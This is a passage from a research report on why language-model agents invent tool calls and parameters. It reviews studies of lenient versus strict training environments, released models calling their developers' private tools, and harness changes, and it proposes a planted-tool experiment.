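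Gecko's full feedback, which also includes simulated results and a judgment of whether the task is complete, greatly improved how models handled requests that none of the listed functions could serve. In one set of these requests, GPT-4o handled 78.45 percent correctly on its own and 93.42 percent after trying out its calls in Gecko. Gemini 3.0 Pro improved from 73.19 to 89.59 percent. Much of the error on such requests can therefore be avoided without retraining, if the agent gets feedback that its first attempt was wrong.

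### Rewards and penalties for invalid calls

Evidence on penalties is just as incomplete. PhGPO subtracts 0.5 for each error, but Li and colleagues did not train a version without that penalty. *ToolRL* compared rewards on a single starting model and found that the choice of reward greatly affected how often the model correctly made no call. But those rewards differed in how they credited partly correct calls, not in how heavily they penalised calls to nonexistent tools. *TruthRL* provides the cleanest comparison of penalties, but those penalties were for wrong answers to factual questions.

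CM2's experiments show a practical obstacle to penalising each bad call. Zhang and colleagues compared rewards for individual steps, whole turns and entire conversations. Step rewards produced the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely than with the coarser rewards. They blame noise in the simulated tools and in the model that judged the checklist, which affects training more often when every step has its own reward. CM2 rewarded steps for meeting requirements but did not penalise invalid calls. A penalty for every rejected call would probably suffer from the same noise, especially with a simulator that rejects valid calls as often as the one in SynthTools. A program that checks names against a list has no such noise, so a penalty tied only to that check should be safer.

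CM2's results on outside tests hint at what its environment did and didn't teach. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 8,000 tool conversations and, separately, trained it on the same conversations by reinforcement learning with simulated tools. On the standard multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the reinforcement-learning version scored 44.5 percent and the fine-tuned version 30.0 percent. On tasks where a necessary function was missing, they scored 32.0 and 27.5 percent.

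Practice in a fairly lenient simulator improved the model's score on tasks with missing tools, though only about a third as much as on the standard tasks. *The Reasoning Trap*, by contrast, reported a sharp deterioration. The smaller gain could be due to the simulator's leniency or to a shortage of practice conversations with missing tools. The score depends on whether the model completed the whole task, so it doesn't show how often the model called a function that wasn't there.

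Separately, these studies have covered most of the steps of a direct test. Ren and colleagues changed the training environment and tested on real tools. Zhang and colleagues switched off Gecko's checks without training a model. *ToolRL* changed the reward for tool calls. Yin and colleagues measured how a model's handling of missing tools changed during training in a single environment. None of them trained the same model under both strict and lenient treatment of invalid calls and then counted the APIs it invented.

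Gecko's design would make such a comparison fairly simple. One copy of a model could practise with the rule that rejects unsupported parameters and another without it, while the same language model writes the responses for both. The prompts would need to leave out some of the tools' parameters, and the documentation would need to take a turn or two to open. Otherwise the agent could read every correct name without using a turn and would have little reason to guess. Varying the number of turns allowed would then test the worked example's prediction that leniency increases guessing when turns are scarce and has little effect when they are plentiful.

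## Tools that the model met only in training

It is hard to tell which training stage produced a call to a popular library, because the library probably appears in both the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks. A tool is easier to trace if the model saw it only in training after pretraining and the current prompt doesn't mention it. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a private tool, `repo_browser.print_tree`, and a user then runs the agent in a harness that offers only a command line. If the agent still calls `repo_browser.print_tree`, it must have learned the name in that later training.

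In the formula above, calls to training-only tools count toward a, the rate at which a model invents calls out of habit. The model may know the tool's name and parameters perfectly, but the tool isn't available, so a knowledge gap doesn't explain the call. These calls are therefore the clearest sign of later training, although counting them misses invented calls with ordinary-looking names, whether those come from habit or guessing.

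### What can spoil the marker

Many tools have common names. A model may call `read_file` because thousands of public programs define a function with that name, whether or not it trained with such a tool. An odd or arbitrary name is better evidence that the call came from the later training, especially if the name doesn't appear in a search of the pretraining text and the model never produced it before that training.

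Private tool names also become public when developers publish the code of their harnesses or users post logs of what their agents did. A tool used only in training for one generation of models may therefore appear in the pretraining text of the next. The prompt also needs checking, including earlier turns of the conversation, which may mention a tool from another harness.

The line between pretraining and later training can be unclear. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and gave the base models extra instructions on how to call tools, since base models normally have no format for tool calls. Two Qwen3.5 base models didn't need the instructions because they already wrote usable tool calls in their own format, presumably because their developers had included examples of tool use in the base models' training data. A habit in a finished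 model may therefore have formed before reinforcement learning.

### Released models that call their developers' tools

The best-documented case concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, examined posted logs of the larger model repairing software and found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a tool that the harness did not define. `apply_patch` is the editing tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use it. When Mavrin added the tool to the harness, this failure disappeared.

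To find other such tools, Mavrin gave the smaller model 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs, with no tools defined, and recorded what it tried to call. It called `container.exec` 4.8 percent of the time, `repo_browser.print_tree` 3.4 percent and `repo_browser.apply_patch` 1.2 percent. Mavrin doesn't say whether the reasoning mentioned any tools by name. But in a later test, when asked to explore a code repository, the model called `print_tree` 29.4 percent of the time, again with no tools defined.

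The model also made up tools when Mavrin asked it to list what `repo_browser` contained. Its answers included more than 170 names. Mavrin compared them with the calls the model had actually made in 1,201 samples:

| `repo_browser` tool | Answers that mentioned it | Calls | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
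| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |
| `list_files` | 10.6% | 2 | Probably another name for `print_tree` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Made up |

Three calls are weak evidence that `open_file` existed in training. Repeated calls wouldn't prove it either, since Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the same invented package name every time. The model's performance is better evidence. It solved 60.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, when Mavrin defined these tools and used the model's own message format. OpenAI had published almost the same score, 60.7 percent. But Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so the match doesn't confirm that each tool existed in training.

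Mavrin calls this behaviour "a strong prior, not a hallucination", but this report counts any call to a tool that the harness doesn't have as an invented API, even if the tool exists elsewhere. The case is strong evidence that later training can cause such calls. `repo_browser.print_tree` is better evidence of this than `apply_patch`, which is both a common phrase and a public tool. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning caused the calls, because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints between those stages. We also can't calculate a rate from the 860 calls, because Mavrin doesn't give the total number of calls.

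*Better Models* (Ronacher, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 invented parameters for the editing tool of Pi, a third-party coding agent. The tool takes a list of edits, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. The models usually filled in both correctly, then added fields that the tool doesn't declare, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`. Opus 4.8 did this about 20 percent of the time when it continued one user's session, but never when it was given a fresh request to edit a file. Older Claude models and the OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tried didn't show the problem.

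Ronacher suspects that the invented fields come from the training environment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts several alternative parameter names and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trained the models in Claude Code or something like it, an invented field would have carried no penalty. Claude Code's editing tool also takes an optional field, `replace_all`, after the old and new text. Ronacher guesses that the models learned to add an extra field there, and that they make up a name for it when Pi's tool doesn't offer one.

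This is the closest thing to a real-world example of lenient training teaching a model to invent fields, but the link to training is a hypothesis. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what environments it used, and the newer models may also differ from the older ones in their pretraining. The invented fields don't show that the model trained on Claude Code's tool, because `requireUnique` isn't part of that tool. If a habit is responsible, the model has learned to add a field at that point and guesses its name. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, since Pi's prompt gives the correct fields. Ronacher also found that removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failures, and that a strict mode, which appears to stop the model from writing undeclared fields, eliminated them.

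### Fine-tuning on runs that used extra tools

An experiment can establish what the released models only suggest, because the experimenters know which tools the model trained with. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, for the task of working out which ingredients produce a given chemical. In use, the model had one tool, `execute`, which runs a command. Some of the training runs came from a harness with three more tools, `propose_retrosynthesis`, `smiles_check` and `verify_answer`, along with written advice and automatic checks. An AI agent wrote these three tools after studying Qwen3.5-9B's failures, so the model's pretraining can't have included them.

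The table gives the share of 100 test problems that each version solved with only the `execute` tool.

| Source of the 500 training runs | Solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with only `execute` | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the richer harness | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, in the richer harness | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with only `execute`, corrected by GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The model that fell to 3 percent repeatedly tried to call the missing tools, and many of its runs used up all their turns as a result. Ye and colleagues don't count the attempts or say which tools the model called.

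The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows of the table. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced both sets of runs on the same problems, and only the harness differed, so imitating that model doesn't explain the drop by itself. Ye and colleagues report one training run for each row. Three runs of their main method on a different task scored 43, 44 and 49 percent, so the nine-point drop is larger than that variation, but not by much. It isn't clear why training on the small model's own runs in the richer harness didn't cause a similar drop. The small model may have used the extra tools less often.

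This was supervised fine-tuning, with no reward involved. It shows that training after pretraining can create calls to missing tools, but not whether reinforcement learning does the same.

The last row of the table shows that a model can learn from a tool without learning to call it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each step that the small model proposed and, where necessary, replaced it with an ordinary command that did the same job as a special tool. The fine-tuned model then carried out many of the same checks through `execute`. On 73 test problems, the original model had put chemical formulas into standard form only when it had the richer harness. The fine-tuned model did so on all 73 without that harness.

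A similar dependence appears after reinforcement learning, though only in scores. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained one agent while its tools and automatic checks evolved, and another with the original ones. It then tested both agents with and without the evolved versions, which raised the first agent's score on the main benchmark by 4.8 points and the second's by 2.0. Calls to the missing tools could explain part of the difference, but so could skills that only work with those tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that removing ready-made tools hurt models with weak command-line skills, which can happen even if a model has no habit of calling those tools. A lower score therefore doesn't show how many calls a model invented.

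### Reinforcement learning with tools that later change

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one set of tools and tested them with another. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and turned its commands into 13 tools. To walk to a drawer, for example, the agent had to call `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. They trained the agents with GRPO and a variant, GiGPO, which also assigns credit to individual steps. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a chore and lost 0.1 for each invalid action.

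After training, the researchers changed the tools in two ways. In the mild version, they only renamed the tools, so that `Go` became `NavigateTo`. In the stronger version, they also merged the 13 tools into 5, and the correct call for going to drawer 1 became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. In both versions, the prompt described the new tools, and the game rejected calls in the old form.

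Each agent used one of three harnesses, the same one in training and testing. The minimal harness gave a one-line description of each tool, the medium one also listed the tools usable at each step, and the rich one added detailed descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. The table shows the percentage of chores that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed.

| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Merged |
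|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimal | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Medium | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Minimal | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Medium | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Minimal | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Medium | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

Renaming did little harm to this model. With the merged tools, the agent trained by GRPO in the minimal harness fell to 2.7 percent, while the untrained model scored 13.5 percent. The two differ only in the reinforcement learning, so the training made the model worse at using tools described in its prompt. In the other five cases, the trained agent still beat the untrained one, even after a large drop.

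Kim and colleagues counted invalid calls only for the GiGPO agents with the merged tools. Invalid calls made up 81.2 percent of all calls in the minimal harness, 75.1 percent in the medium one and 4.3 percent in the rich one. An agent had 50 turns, so it could still finish a chore after many rejected calls. The counts include wrong arguments as well as nonexistent tools, and the study has no count for the untrained model, so the counts don't show how much of the problem training caused.

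In Kim and colleagues' examples of failed calls, agents that had trained with `Go` wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, which exist in neither the old nor the new set of tools. One wrote `navigate_to`, a value from the new set, as if it were a tool. The examples don't repeat the old tool names, so a search for those exact names would have missed them all. Training seems to have left a habit of making one short call for each movement, with the model improvising the name. Pretraining may have contributed to the names, since `GoTo` is an obvious function name and ALFWorld's "go to" commands have been public since 2021.

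The training environment rejected and penalized invalid calls, so the agents learned the correct names of 13 fixed tools. But they had little reason to read the tool descriptions, which never changed. Varying the names during training might have given them a reason. The rich harness nearly always helped agents cope with the merged tools, but because it was also present during testing, the experiment can't show whether the agents had learned to read the prompt better or just had more to read.

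The pattern held in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a general `Click` tool, then split that tool into five. With GiGPO and a minimal harness, the purchase success rate fell from 54.7 to 33.5 percent and the average number of turns doubled. With a harness that also displayed the selected product options, the rate fell only from 65.3 to 61.9 percent.

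Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four harnesses. In those harnesses, two versions of reinforcement learning raised the share of solved tasks by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points over the fine-tuned model they started from. In a fifth harness that the model had not seen, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

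The mix of searching, editing and testing depended mostly on the harness. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the same model differed by 0.17 to 0.35 between two harnesses, while the models before and after reinforcement learning differed by at most 0.003 in the same harness. This is only weak evidence against a strong habit carrying over from one harness to another, because Le and colleagues sorted actions by type and didn't report calls to missing tools. The models also solved only about 6 percent of the tasks, so their training may have been too slight to form a habit.

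### A test with planted tools

A direct test would give a model fictional tools that appear only during reinforcement learning, then remove them and count how often the model still calls them. The starting model needs searchable pretraining and fine-tuning data, as Olmo 3 has, so that the experimenters can confirm that the tools' names don't occur there. The names should be arbitrary, such as `dorvane` for a tool that looks up records, because any model might produce a descriptive name like `record_lookup` by chance.

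The experimenters would make ten such names and pick five at random to plant. The other five never appear in training, so calls to them measure how often a model produces a name of this kind by accident. At least three copies of the starting model are necessary:

- one that gets no reinforcement learning
- one that trains in a strict environment
- one that trains in a lenient environment, on the same tasks and with the same reward for finishing them

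In most training tasks, the prompt has to list the planted tools, because the model would never discover `dorvane` by trial and error. But if the prompt always lists them, the strict and lenient environments will treat every call to `dorvane` identically. So in perhaps a fifth of the tasks, the prompt should omit the tools and offer a slower way to finish. In those tasks, the strict environment rejects a call to `dorvane` as an unknown tool, and the lenient one runs it. A fourth copy of the model could train with the tools listed in every task, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, to show whether practice alone creates the habit of calling them when they aren't listed.

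In the final test, all copies get new tasks in which the planted tools would be useful but no longer exist. The prompt lists ordinary tools that can do the job. The harness must record what the model writes before any filter or strict mode changes it. It should keep separate counts of calls to the exact planted names, calls to altered versions of those names, and calls to any other nonexistent tool.

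If knowledge gaps from pretraining were the whole explanation, the planted names would disappear along with the tools, and all copies would invent other tools at about the same rate. The reinforcement learning explanation predicts that the trained copies will invent more, and that the lenient copy will invent the most. The kind of invention would show what training had changed:

| Result after withdrawal | Most likely reading |
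|---|---|
| No copy calls planted tools, and all invent other tools equally often | This training left neither a habit nor extra guessing |
| Strict and lenient copies call planted tools equally often | Reinforcement learning created a habit, and leniency didn't matter |
| The lenient copy calls planted tools much more often | Leniency reinforced the habit |
| Trained copies avoid planted tools but invent more ordinary-looking ones | Training increased guessing, with names that probably come from pretraining |

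The test needs enough tasks to detect a low rate of planted calls. If a copy makes none in 1,000 tasks, its true rate is probably below 0.3 percent (the usual 95 percent limit is about 3 divided by the number of tasks). A trained copy with the 2 percent rate from the earlier made-up table would make about 20. The experimenters would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, since Santillana's two runs of one recipe gave very different results.

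Planted tools can't measure gaps in a model's knowledge of real APIs, because every copy starts with no knowledge of `dorvane`. The test can't show how often a model lacks the right parameter for `complete_lifecycle_action`, or how many everyday inventions such gaps cause. It estimates a, and partly e through the other invented tools, but not g. Even a large effect would show only that this kind of training can cause invention. How much it causes in a commercial agent would depend on that agent's training environments and on how far its users' tools differ from the tools in those environments.
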